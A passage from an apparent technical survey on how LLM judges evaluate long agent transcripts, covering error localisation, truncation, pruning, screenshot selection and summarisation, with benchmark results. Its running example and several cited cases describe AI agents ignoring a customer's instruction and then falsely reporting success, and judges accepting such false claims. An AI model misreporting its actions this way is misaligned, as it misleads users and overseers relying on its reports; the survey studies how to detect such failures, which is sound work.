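In one example, an agent retrieves a film ranking at step 12, compares it with another ranking at step 16, and reports five shared films at step 19, when the correct answer is six. The table from step 12 includes the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the agent left it out of the comparison at step 16. Following the links from step 19 back to steps 16 and 12 shows that the information was still correct at step 12, so DeFA attributes the error to step 16.

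On 184 Who&When runs, DeFA with the model GLM-5.2 identified the exact step where the error occurred in 52.7%, versus 43.5% for the best of seven other methods. Its accuracy was 45.8% on runs of 11 to 32 steps but only 17.2% on runs of 33 to 130 steps. It still beat the other methods on these longest runs, where a random guess would be right at most 3% of the time. The 60-step refund conversation is in this longest group, so DeFA would usually identify the wrong step in a conversation of that length.

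The links themselves seem to help. When Deng and colleagues removed the links that show how errors spread, but kept the candidate steps and their evidence, accuracy fell to 40.2%, with 23 fewer runs judged correctly. The correct step was among DeFA's candidates in 83.2% of runs, but even with the links, DeFA had the correct step available and chose another in about 30% of all runs.

These results don't show whether dependency tracking helps a judge tell faulty transcripts from correct ones. DeFA takes it as given that a run failed, and every run in TELBench contains an error, so neither test measures how often the method would flag a correct transcript.

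### The refund conversation as a record

A useful record of the refund conversation would contain at least three entries:

| Step | Entry | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The refund must go to the original card | Customer's constraint, still in force |
| 31 | The agent sent the refund to store credit | Action and resulting state |
| 60 | The agent said it issued the refund as asked | Claim |

The judge next has to link step 4 to step 31. This is hard because at step 31 the agent ignored the customer's earlier instruction, so a search for steps that use earlier information might miss the link. The judge needs to compare entries on the same subject, here the destination of the refund, even when the later step doesn't refer to the earlier one.

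*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) checks dialogues for contradictions with earlier turns. A model converts each turn into short facts with a subject, a relation and an object, and marks whether a property can have only one value at a time. Software then compares new facts with earlier ones on the same subject. It skips earlier facts that the user has explicitly revised, so a change of mind at step 20 would not cause a false alarm at step 31.

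Their method reached an average F1 of 79.8% at detecting contradictions and drift, compared with 60.4% for GPT-4o with the full history. The test had only six dialogues, each designed around a mechanism the software handles. GPT-4o scored 47.8% even when it saw only the current turn, so it could detect or guess some of the planted errors without comparing turns.

Once the judge has linked the refund entries, the checks are simple. Store credit conflicts with the original card, which also makes the claim at step 60 false. The judge traces that claim back to the refund and stops at step 31, because the correct instruction was available at that step. It then fails the transcript and names step 31. In the clean twin, the refund goes to the original card and both checks pass.

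### When the constraint is missing from the record

Now suppose the judge never recorded the instruction at step 4, because nothing at that point marked it as important. The other two entries, which record that the agent issued a refund and said so, are consistent, so the judge passes the transcript. Its neat record may make the verdict look more reliable than it is.

A stricter judge could require a reason for every important choice. DRIFT, for example, might rate the evidence for choosing store credit as missing. But without step 4, the clean twin has no recorded reason for choosing the original card either. The judge would flag both transcripts, and its discrimination would still be zero, unless another source, such as the company's refund policy, sets a default destination.

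Missing entries are a practical problem. Shil and Samui found that fragmented facts and ambiguous names were the most common sources of failure. In DeFA, if steps 4 and 31 fall into different segments, the model examining step 31 gets only a summary of step 4, which might omit the card.

Errors at each stage also compound. If a judge records 90% of the relevant constraints, links 90% of those to the right step and checks 90% of the links correctly, it catches 73% of violations, assuming that the stages fail independently. Recording more constraints helps the judge catch more violations but creates more chances for false alarms. With 20 recorded constraints and five later steps to check against each, the judge makes 100 checks. If each check has a 1% chance of finding a conflict that isn't there, the judge will flag 63% of correct transcripts.

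A judge could rely less on the record by also working backwards. For every action that moves money or is hard to undo, it would search the whole transcript for the customer's statements and the policy rules about that action. At step 31, it would search for what the customer had said about where the refund should go, which makes the instruction at step 4 much easier to find. But this method needs an action to start from. If the customer had asked for an emailed receipt at step 4 and the agent had never sent one, the judge would need a record of her requests to find the omission.

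## What is lost when a transcript is cut to fit?

Developers often shorten transcripts before judging because the full text exceeds the context window, costs too much to process or contains a lot of irrelevant material. Truncation drops a stretch of the transcript by position, while pruning removes or shortens parts based on their content. Both can remove evidence the judge needs. For example, a judge can connect step 4 with step 31 only if both steps are in its input.

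Comparing a faulty transcript with its clean twin shows when a cut has made the error impossible to detect. If the cut removes every difference between the two, no judge can tell them apart, however good it is. Mohammadi's reply-only judge had zero discrimination for this reason on faults that left the reply unchanged.

Cutting a transcript is especially likely to hide errors that depend on two distant steps. Keeping 32 of the 60 steps in the refund conversation, for example, preserves 53% of the steps but only 28% of the pairs of steps (496 of 1,770).

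### Keeping only the end

With a budget of 48,000 tokens, a judge that reads only the end of the refund conversation gets steps 29 to 60. Those steps include the refund to store credit but not the customer's instruction in step 4. The faulty transcript still differs from its clean twin, where the refund goes to her card, but the judge has no way to determine which she wanted. Starting from step 4 would take 85,500 tokens, almost the whole transcript.

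Cutting the early steps of a transcript hides violations of anything established in them, such as a constraint or a price. It can also cause false alarms. If the agent checked the customer's eligibility at step 10 and that step is cut, a judge that looks for the check may conclude that the agent skipped it.

Some judges of agents that operate apps and websites see only a small part of the run. *FocusMem* (2026), a paper on memory for such agents, describes a judge that reads only the last five screenshots. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more severe cut on 931 runs by phone agents, which people had labelled as successes or failures. A judge that saw only the final screen, as an image and a text description of its elements, matched the human label in 76.4% to 83.8% of runs, depending on the model. A judge that saw up to 48 screenshots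 spread evenly over the run matched it in 84.9% to 90.9%.

For the same model, the gap was 4 to 14 percentage points. The two judges had different instructions, so the missing screens may not explain the whole gap. The final screen was often enough, probably because many phone tasks end with the result still visible.

### Keeping both ends

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested how well models pick out successful attempts by agents working on the command line. Their verifier, a judge that scores each attempt from 0 to 1, read the task followed by the agent's visible messages, commands and outputs. If this text exceeded the verifier's token budget, the middle was cut, with 25% of the budget used for the start of the text and 75% for the end. The budget was 48,000 tokens on one benchmark and 128,000 on a harder one.

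With the smaller budget, the first 12,000 tokens would hold steps 1 to 8 of the refund conversation, and the remaining 36,000 would hold steps 37 to 60.

| Cut to 48,000 tokens | Steps kept | Instruction (step 4) | Refund (step 31) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End only | 29–60 | Lost | Kept |
| First 25%, last 75% | 1–8 and 37–60 | Kept | Lost |
| Half from each end | 1–16 and 45–60 | Kept | Lost |

The 25/75 cut removes the only step at which the twins differ, so the judge can't tell them apart. It sees the customer's instruction and a closing message in which the agent claims to have followed it. The judge is prompted to rely on evidence in the log and not to trust the agent's claims of success. If it follows that prompt, it might mark the conversation down because it can't find the refund, but it would mark the clean twin down for the same reason. Keeping step 31 under the 25/75 rule requires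 a budget of at least 60,000 tokens.

The rule probably suits terminal tasks, where the requirements come at the start and the agent's final tests come near the end. It is riskier when decisive mistakes happen in the middle of a run, as they often did in Qi and colleagues' benchmark.

Suvarna and colleagues don't isolate the effect of the cut, and their results don't consistently favor the larger token budget. They had the open model GLM-5.2 choose the best of 32 attempts per task by a smaller model. On the benchmark with the smaller budget, 48,000 tokens, this raised success from 42.0% with random selection to 64.6%, or 53% of the gain that perfect selection would bring. On the benchmark with the larger budget, GLM-5.2 achieved 65% of the possible gain. When it chose among its own attempts, it achieved 74% of the possible gain with the smaller budget and 52% with the larger one.

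### Stripping tool outputs

Tool outputs are an obvious thing to cut because they take up so much space. If they made up 76.5% of the refund conversation, as they do in *IdeaTrail*, removing them would leave about 21,000 tokens. The evidence of the refund error would remain, because the instruction is in the customer's message and the refund's destination is in the agent's tool call.

Cutting tool outputs from a transcript removes the evidence of what each action achieved. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on verifying the work of computer-using agents, distinguishes an action log, which records an attempted file edit, from the file itself, which can show whether the change persisted. Without tool outputs, a judge can't tell that a refund tool returned an error, or that the agent quoted $60 after an order lookup returned $80.

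Dropping text does little harm when the same information appears elsewhere in the input. When Wang and colleagues gave judges three full-resolution screenshots, adding text descriptions of the screen elements changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The screenshots already showed most of what the descriptions contained. A text-only support transcript usually has no second copy of a tool's response, so cutting the response removes that information from the input.

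Developers can also shorten outputs without removing their content. Since formatting adds about 50% to the median *IdeaTrail* run, a more compact format could save up to a third of the tokens. But the judge still needs enough labels to tell a price from an order number.

### Removing repeats

Agents often reread the same file or look up the same order. Replacing only the repeated output with a reference to its first appearance saves space and keeps the repeated call visible to the judge. Deleting the whole step prevents the judge from detecting that the agent was stuck in a loop.

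Near-duplicates are riskier to cut because the small difference between them may be the error. One common measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Suppose the agent looks up the order before and after the refund, and each result contains 100 distinct words, 98 of which appear in both. The similarity is 98 / 102, or 0.96, but the words that differ could show where the money went.

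In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest a loose similarity threshold of 0.7 for grouping repeated past outputs while preparing the system, when losing a variant does little harm. They are stricter with the transcript that the judge reads, where they replace only identical or almost identical text.

### Selecting key screenshots

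A selective judge tries to keep whatever bears on the task, wherever it occurs. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, introduced WebJudge, which does this for web agents in three stages:

1. A model lists the task's key points, such as the location and minimum rating for a restaurant search.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps screenshots that reach a threshold, which is 3 in the official settings that *FocusMem* describes, up to a maximum of 50.
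3. The model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full list of actions, then returns success or failure.

Xue and colleagues compared three judges with human labels on 300 web tasks. All three judges used OpenAI's o4-mini, and the agents they judged included OpenAI's Operator, whose runs often exceeded 100 screenshots.

| Judge | Screenshots | Agreement: average across agents | Agreement: Operator |
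|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Evaluation | Last one | 79.5% | 73.3% |
| WebVoyager | All | 78.7% | 78.3% |
| WebJudge | Selected | 85.7% | 83.7% |

As Operator's runs got longer, agreement fell markedly for the first two judges but stayed relatively high for WebJudge, even at 80 steps. All three judged the same tasks, so harder tasks alone don't explain the difference. But the WebVoyager judge also read the agent's final answer, which WebJudge ignores. Xue and colleagues identify false claims in those answers as a main reason for the WebVoyager judge's errors. The comparison therefore combines the effect of selecting screenshots with the effect of leaving out the final answer.

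An agreement rate also doesn't show which way a judge errs. *StructAgent* (2026) used a WebJudge-style judge that agreed with people on 129 of 150 runs, passing 7 failures and rejecting 14 successes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested WebJudge on 140 runs labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators, and also tested their own judge, the Universal Verifier. The table restates the two judges' error rates as recall on failed runs and false alarms on successful ones.

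| Judge | Model | Own set: recall | Own set: false alarms | Own set: discrimination | Outside set: recall | Outside set: false alarms | Outside set: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 55% | 24% | 0.31 | 40% | 12% | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 90% | 44% | 0.46 | 72% | 18% | 0.54 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 78% | 33% | 0.45 | 60% | 12% | 0.48 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 93% | 57% | 0.36 | 74% | 29% | 0.45 |
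| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 99% | 32% | 0.67 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |

Switching WebJudge to GPT-5.2 made it stricter but worse at telling successful runs from failed ones. With that model, the WebVoyager judge, which reads up to 30 screenshots without selecting them by relevance, did better than WebJudge on both sets. Selecting screenshots therefore doesn't always work better than reading more of the run. WebJudge may have been at a disadvantage, though, because Rosset and colleagues list its cap as 5 screenshots in one place and about 30 to 50 in another.

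The Universal Verifier instead scores every screenshot against each success criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each, so strong evidence for one criterion doesn't crowd out the only evidence for another. This selection isn't the only source of its advantage, since Rosset and colleagues attribute about half of the improvement in agreement during development to better criteria alone.

### What a relevance filter overlooks

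Keeping only the parts of a transcript most relevant to the task can hide actions that nobody requested. If a shopping agent buys the right product but also adds a warranty, a screenshot of the warranty may score low on relevance to every requirement. Rosset and colleagues therefore added a separate pass over the run to check for side effects.

Scoring screenshots or steps one at a time also misses evidence that matters only in combination. WebJudge takes its key points from a task description written in advance, but the refund customer states her requirement during the conversation. A selector given only the fact that she wants a refund will probably keep step 31 and might drop a passing remark about her card at step 4. To identify that remark as relevant, the selector has to look for requirements in her messages.

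There is still a good reason to prune. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the decisive screenshot in the judge's input and added other screenshots from the same run. The judge's performance fell as they added more, but it did not fall when they added the same number of tokens in meaningless images. In this test, the related screenshots caused the drop, not the length of the input. However, the experimenters already knew which screenshot was decisive, whereas a real selector has to find it.

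Wan and colleagues' own judge starts from a text timeline written by a model, then can choose a screenshot and ask a question about it, for up to eight rounds, so it isn't limited to one selection. If the timeline doesn't show where the refund went, such a judge could go back to step 31.

Sun and colleagues also let their verifier inspect further evidence. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and an agent's completion message alone isn't enough for it to mark a requirement as met. If a cut had removed step 31, the verifier would mark "refund the original card" as unknown.

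In tests on Android tasks, the verifier decided 82% of runs and was right on 95.1% of those, while a single-pass judge decided every run and was right on 78.4%. The verifier could also inspect the device's files and databases, so abstaining wasn't its only advantage. When it has only a recording, it uses a single-pass verdict for unresolved runs, which removes much of the protection abstaining provides.

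### Dividing a budget by importance

A fixed budget forces a choice between covering more steps and showing each in more detail. When Wang and colleagues held the budget roughly constant, GPT-5-mini judged phone runs more accurately with fewer, more detailed screenshots. It was right on 91.2% of runs with 16 screenshots at a quarter of full resolution, and on 86.6% with 192 screenshots at 1/64.

LiteTrajEval, the method that Phan and colleagues developed at Huawei, gives different steps different amounts of detail. It limits each transcript to 50,000 characters and makes one judge call:

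1. Text-matching rules label each step as normal, a warning or an error. A language model writes these rules in advance from past outputs.
2. Software compacts structured outputs and replaces repeated text with references.
3. Each output gets a minimum length, which is higher for warnings and highest for errors. An output shorter than its minimum stays whole.
4. If the transcript is still too long, the algorithm shortens the longest normal outputs to the length of the next longest, then shortens them all together. It stops when the transcript fits or the outputs reach their minimum. If necessary, it then does the same with warnings and finally with errors.
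5. Within each shortened output, it favours passages that are relevant to the task and the step's input and that don't repeat each other.

If the transcript still exceeds the budget after all this, the software simply cuts it off.

In symbols, output i has length ℓᵢ and gets a final allowance cᵢ, with

min(ℓᵢ, Mₛ) ≤ cᵢ ≤ ℓᵢ and Σ cᵢ ≤ B

Here Mₛ is the minimum for the step's status s, and B is the budget left for outputs after the task and final answer.

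Two normal outputs of 4,000 and 2,500 characters and an error output of 3,000 total 9,500 characters, so a budget of 6,000 requires cutting 3,500. The algorithm first cuts the longer normal output to 2,500 characters, which saves 1,500. It then cuts both normal outputs to 1,500 each, which saves the other 2,000 and leaves the error output whole.

This assumes that the minimum for normal outputs is 1,500 or less. With a minimum of 1,800, the normal outputs would take up 3,600 characters, and the algorithm would have to cut the error output to 2,400.

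At four characters per token, the refund conversation has 360,000 characters, so LiteTrajEval could keep only about 830 of the 6,000 characters in an average step. The refund tool returned a success message at step 31, so a rule that looks for error messages would label the step normal and give it the least protection. The evidence could still survive, because the method keeps each step's input, which may include the refund's destination, and shortens long outputs first. The customer's message would probably stay whole if the transcript stores it as a separate entry of a few hundred characters, but if her instruction were one sentence in a long email, it would survive only if the algorithm selected that passage.

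### LiteTrajEval against AgentRx

Phan and colleagues compared LiteTrajEval with AgentRx, a diagnostic method that makes several model calls per run. They tested both methods with GPT-5-mini on 44 runs from Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent system, and 29 retail customer-service runs. The localisation figures below are shares of the human-marked failure regions in the runs that each method flagged.

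| Measure | Magentic-One: AgentRx | Magentic-One: LiteTrajEval | Retail: AgentRx | Retail: LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs flagged | 97.7% | 97.7% | 86.2% | 89.6% |
| Failure located within one step | 40.2% | 66.2% | 51.8% | 78.6% |
| Failure located within three steps | 45.4% | 83.1% | 59.2% | 82.1% |

Judging all 73 runs cost $0.42 with LiteTrajEval and $2.46 with AgentRx, and took 31 minutes instead of about 4.4 hours.

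In one retail run, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose but keep the rest of her order, and the agent cancelled the whole order. Like the refund to store credit, the cancellation went through without an error message. LiteTrajEval identified the faulty step, while AgentRx flagged an unrelated policy breach much earlier in the run. Without a judge, the labelling rules flagged only 31.0% of the failed retail runs, so they would miss many failures like this one.

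Every run in the test had failed, so the test could not measure how often LiteTrajEval flags a correct run. A company that judges all its traffic needs to know that rate.

The localisation scores also favour methods that name more steps. In the hose example, LiteTrajEval named steps 31, 33 and 35, and AgentRx named only step 11. With a tolerance of three steps, one guess covers 7 steps, while three widely spaced guesses cover 21. The measure has no penalty for wrong guesses, so part of LiteTrajEval's lead may come from naming more steps.

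The test doesn't show how much the 50,000-character limit reduces accuracy either, because Phan and colleagues didn't run the same judge on uncut transcripts. The retail runs averaged 35,870 characters, so most of them probably needed little or no cutting. The Magentic-One runs are more informative because they averaged 82,607 characters, and the longest had 360,899, about the length of the refund conversation.

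### When long transcripts get no score

A system can also skip any transcript that doesn't fit, which amounts to cutting all of it. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reads a coding agent's run and its proposed patch, then estimates the probability that the patch resolves the issue. For each of 500 software tasks, the agent made 32 attempts and the judge selected the one with the highest probability. The table shows how often the selected attempt was correct.

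| Context window | Share of attempts scored | Best-of-32 success |
|---|---|---|
| 16k tokens | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32k | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64k | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128k | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256k | 100% | 74.4% |

Attempts that exceed the judge's window get no score and drop out of the selection, so the rise from 66.8% to 74.4% with a longer window isn't necessarily evidence that the judge reads better. With a 16k window, the judge scored only about 80 of the 16,000 attempts, which left most tasks with no scored attempt. Qwen3-Coder-Max, apparently the agent in this test, achieves 67.0% with a single attempt, so selection with the 16k window, at 66.8%, did about as well as picking at random.

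Best-of-32 success therefore depends both on how many attempts the judge can score and on how well it ranks them. Suppose 4 of the 32 attempts at a task are correct and all 4 are too long for the window. Even a perfect judge would fail. With a larger window it would succeed, even though it was no better at telling good attempts from bad ones. This kind of loss may be common, because *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that successful runs were on average 10% longer than failed runs on the same task.

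Scoring more attempts would do little good, or even harm, if the judge ranked the long ones badly. The overall gain therefore suggests that the scores for longer attempts were useful, but it doesn't show whether they were as accurate as those for short ones. Shum and colleagues could check this by calculating the AUROC separately for short and long attempts in the 256k setting, where every attempt gets a score.

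## What is lost when the judge reads a summary?

In summarise-then-judge, a model condenses the transcript and the judge grades the condensed version without seeing the original. A summary could fit steps 4, 31 and 60 of the refund conversation into fewer than 100 tokens, which cutting by position could not do. But the summariser then has to read all 90,000 tokens instead of the judge. It can also add false statements, which rule-based shortening doesn't do.

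### Ways to condense a run

The simplest kind of summary is free-form. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested summaries of three to six sentences in *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*. At that length, a summary of the refund conversation would have at most one sentence for every ten steps.

A form with fixed fields specifies what the summariser should look for. *GenMem* (2026), a memory system for agents, prompts for the steps that most affected the answer, the evidence visible in the run and any signs of failure. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses four fields for coding runs: the task goal, the context the agent explored, the edits it made and an overview of its path.

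Other systems describe each step separately. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues produce "behavior narratives" by giving a model each action with the screenshots before and after it, and the model describes what changed. The judge reads these descriptions in order, along with the first and last screenshots. The judge in *DigiData* (2025), a dataset for phone agents, also reads a description of every step plus the first and last screens. This format covers every step, but a model that describes step 31 alone isn't given what the customer said at step 4.

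Very long records may need summaries of summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for misuse of its computer-use tools. A model first summarizes each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. It then combines many of those summaries, usually from one user, into a report on overall usage.

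### Two summaries of the refund conversation

A free summary of the faulty transcript might read:

> The customer asked for a refund. The agent verified her account, looked up the order and issued the refund, and the refund tool returned a success message. The agent then told her that it had issued the refund as she asked.

Every sentence is true, but the error is gone, and the same summary would fit the clean twin. Another summary of about the same length keeps the error:

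> The customer asked for a refund and said at step 4 that it must go to her original card. At step 31, the agent issued the refund as store credit. At step 60, it told her it had refunded her as she asked.

This version mentions both the card and the store credit, so the judge can fail the transcript and name step 31. The worst summary would state the agent's claim as fact: "The agent refunded the customer as she had asked." That sentence is false and gives the judge a reason to pass the transcript.

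### How the losses multiply

A judge catches an error through a summary only if the summary keeps it and the judge then recognises it:

recall = k · r

If a summary keeps 80% of the errors and the judge recognises 90% of those, recall is 72%. If a second model condenses the summary and keeps 80% of the remaining errors, recall drops to 58%.

The judge will also flag some transcripts whose summaries contain no error. If it does so at a rate f, its recall rises to k·r + (1 − k)·f, but its discrimination is only k·(r − f). With f at 10%, recall is 74% and discrimination is 0.64.

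The refund error is more easily lost because the summary has to keep two passages. If each has an independent 80% chance of being kept, one summary keeps both 64% of the time. The judge then catches 58% of such errors after one layer of summarization and 37% after two.

Summarising can still improve on single-pass judging, because a summary can put the customer's instruction right next to the refund. If a judge finds 50% of errors in full transcripts and 90% of the errors that a summary keeps, it will find more errors by reading summaries as long as they keep more than 56% of errors.

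These calculations assume that the errors a summariser drops are no harder to recognise than the ones it keeps, and that each layer drops errors at random. A summariser that repeats the agent's account breaks both assumptions, because it keeps the errors the agent admits and loses those the agent misreports, such as the refund error. Suppose the agent admits half of its errors and misreports the rest, and each layer keeps 95% of the admitted errors and 65% of the misreported ones. The average is still 80%, but after two layers the judge catches 81% of the admitted errors and 38% of the misreported ones.

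### What dialogue summaries get wrong

In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had annotators mark the errors in summaries of 192 chats between a person and an AI assistant. The chats had 4 to 20 turns. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries, which had 2 to 9 sentences.

Of these summaries, 70.3% contained at least one hallucination, meaning that they included something that wasn't in the chat or changed something that was. In 29.7%, a whole turn was missing, most often from the middle of the chat. By a stricter standard that counted any missing detail, 73.4% were incomplete, although a summary has to leave out some details. The chats were too short to overflow the context window, so that can't explain the omissions.

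Ramnath and colleagues also found "viewpoint distortion" in 20.8% of the summaries, meaning that the summary presents a speaker's statement as a fact. (A summary could have more than one kind of error.) In one example, an assistant says it is looking up a recipe, and the summary reports that it began looking, although nothing in the chat shows that it did. A summary could likewise report that an agent followed an instruction when the agent only claimed to have done so.

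Ramnath and colleagues then asked four judges to find the errors by comparing each summary with the chat. They report each judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its recall and the share of correct summaries it accepts. Discrimination in the table is twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

| Error in the summary | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips a turn | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
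| Presents a statement as fact | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Connects the wrong items | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Changes the meaning | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.04 |

Ramnath and colleagues acknowledge that strict annotators may partly explain the low scores for changed meaning. But these judges could read the original chat, whereas a judge in summarise-then-judge has only the summary, so it can't check for omissions or distortions unless the summary contradicts itself. A developer could add a model that checks the summary against the transcript, but that model would have to process the same long input.

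### Do fixed fields help?

A little evidence suggests that structure helps a summary keep more. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) compared free and structured prose on four texts of 68 to 131 tokens. Structured prose scored 1.00 on the paper's retention measure in every case, while free prose scored 0.58 to 0.67. The structured versions were at least twice as long as the free ones, which could explain the difference.

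How often a summary's entries are supported also depends on what each field is meant to record. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined the structured summaries that agents rely on when their history outgrows the context window. They checked whether 26,881 entries from 667 summaries were supported by the tool outputs or the previous summary. Only 3.4% of exact identifiers and 11.1% of constraints lacked support, compared with 21.0% of decisions, 67.7% of open tasks and 86.1% of pending user requests.

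The last figure, 86.1%, is the share of those entries labelled unsupported, not the share that were false. The original task instructions didn't count as a source, so an accurate restatement of the user's request could be labelled unsupported. The model that labelled the entries also tended to overstate the unsupported share. Still, a field for recording what happened seems safer than one for interpreting it or proposing what should come next.

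Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs, 29 of which failed on an action that carried out a summary entry. In 15 of those 29, the entry had restated the task with a different meaning. For example, one user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary recorded the task as sending the film list, and the agent sent every title. If a summary similarly reduced "refund my original card" to "refund the customer", a judge reading it would grade the agent against the wrong instruction.

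Repeated summarising also adds errors. Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and open tasks reappeared in the next summary, but each new summary still contained about four such items. The formula for two layers counts only what each layer loses, so it omits these added errors.

Duan and colleagues tell their summariser to describe observable actions and edits without inferring whether they are correct. That is a sensible rule for a judge's input, since otherwise the summariser would be giving the verdict. But it may produce summaries of successful and failed runs that look much alike. To measure this, Duan and colleagues converted texts into vectors and compared distances between runs on the same task:

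Δ = d(pass, fail) − ½ · [d(pass, pass) + d(fail, fail)]

A larger Δ means that successful and failed runs differ more than runs with the same outcome do. Δ was 0.033 for the code the agents submitted, 0.020 for the summary field on edits and 0.005 for the whole summary. These vectors mostly capture the general content of a text, so a decisive detail such as "store credit" might barely change them even if a judge would easily notice it. Duan and colleagues used the summaries to estimate agents' benchmark scores from a few tasks, and did not test whether a judge could grade runs from them.

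### Summaries of changes in AgentRewardBench

In *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (April 2025), Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues made an early comparison of judges with different inputs. They collected 1,302 runs by web agents on tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts labelled whether each run succeeded, caused side effects or went in circles. On a subset with a second annotator, the two annotators agreed about success in 89.3% of runs.

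Most of the judges read the final web page together with the agent's actions and reasoning. NNetNav, a judge from earlier work, instead reads model-written summaries of how the page changed from step to step. In the table, precision is the share of the runs a judge passed that had really succeeded. The next column shows what Lù and colleagues call recall, the share of successful runs that the judge passed. The last column is calculated from precision and recall.

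| Judge | Model | Main evidence | Precision | Successful runs passed | Failed runs passed per 100 successful runs in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNetNav | Llama 3.3 70B | Summaries of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% | 75 |
| Simplified judge | Llama 3.3 70B | Final page as text | 67.7% | 79.0% | 38 |
| Simplified judge | GPT-4o | Final page as text | 69.8% | 83.1% | 36 |
| AER | GPT-4o | Caption of the final page | 67.7% | 71.9% | 34 |
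| AER | GPT-4o | Screenshot of the final page | 67.6% | 71.5% | 34 |

With the same model, NNetNav's judge, which read summaries of changes, passed about twice as many failed runs as the judge that read the final page. The summaries may not be the only cause, because the two judges had different prompts and NNetNav passed any run it rated 4 or 5 out of 5. The two versions of AER are more alike, and replacing the final screenshot with a model's caption made almost no difference, so describing one page seems to lose little that the judge needs.

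The GPT-4o judge often accepted the agent's reasoning when that reasoning was wrong. In one run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the agent opened the second item in the first row of a shop page but described it as the item in the second row, and the judge accepted the description. Lù and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't report how often they occurred. These judges read the reasoning directly, but a summariser that includes it could pass on the same false claims, possibly without noting that they came from the agent. NNetNav's summaries describe page changes, so misleading reasoning is probably not why its precision was low.

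Newer judges are stricter. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 AgentRewardBench runs in November 2026. The judges that generate text reached 77% to 89% precision but passed only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. They read the final page as text, cut to 12,000 characters, and the agent's reasoning, cut to 400 characters per step, so they may have rejected some runs because the evidence was missing. None of these judges read NNetNav-style summaries, so the results don't show whether newer models would make better use of them.

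### Summaries against the original record

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues varied what the judge read but kept the task the same. An agent based on GPT-5 Mini attempted each of 361 desktop tasks ten times, and a judge picked the best attempt. A single attempt succeeded 49.8% of the time.

| What the judge read | Success of the chosen attempt |
|---|---|
| Summary of 3 to 6 sentences | 55.0% |
| Screenshots only | 56.0% |
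| A caption for each screenshot | 56.8% |
| A description of what changed at each step | 60.2% |

The short summary did about as well as the screenshots, with a difference of roughly four tasks. But the judge could see only 50 screenshots across all ten attempts, or five from each, so the comparison is between a summary and a heavily cut record. Step-by-step descriptions of changes did best, which suggests that some of the evidence lies in the differences between consecutive screens. With 361 tasks, each success rate has a margin of error of about five percentage points, although using the same tasks throughout makes the differences between them somewhat more precise.

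When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues reviewed the judge's choices among attempts by the larger GPT-5, they found 12 real mistakes. Eight came from errors in the descriptions, such as a missed minus sign. In the other four, the agent had overwritten its own correct work with further clicks. The judge preferred these failed attempts, which had long, detailed descriptions, to successful ones in which a short program did everything in one step.

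The phone-agent benchmark from Wang and colleagues includes a judge, adapted from AgentRewardBench, that reads the last screen and a step-by-step summary of the run. Depending on the model, it was 3.4 to 8.8 percentage points more accurate than a judge given only the last screen. Compared with the judge given up to 48 screenshots, it was 1.2 points more accurate with two models and 0.8 to 8.0 points less accurate with three. The prompts differed here too, but the results fit the idea that a summary is better than the last screen alone and, with some models, worse than more of the screenshots.

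In an Anthropic study by Sumers and colleagues, staff compared summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original interactions and rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. But a summary complete enough to reveal spam can still omit which card a customer named. The researchers do not report how often verdicts based on summaries differed from verdicts based on the full record.

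They use summaries mainly because some harm is visible only across many interactions. One request to click a button looks harmless, but thousands of them might be a scheme to defraud advertisers. When a usage report suggested a violation, reviewers read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. This check can expose false alarms but not misuse that the report left out.

Direct evidence on judging from summaries is therefore thin. No published experiment appears to have given the same judge, with the same prompt, both full transcripts and their summaries, using transcripts with inserted errors and matching copies without them. Such an experiment could also follow Mohammadi's recommendation to report separately how well the judge distinguishes faulty from clean transcripts when the fault reaches its input and when it doesn't. That would show whether the summariser lost the errors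 or the judge failed to recognise them.

### Keeping a route back to the transcript

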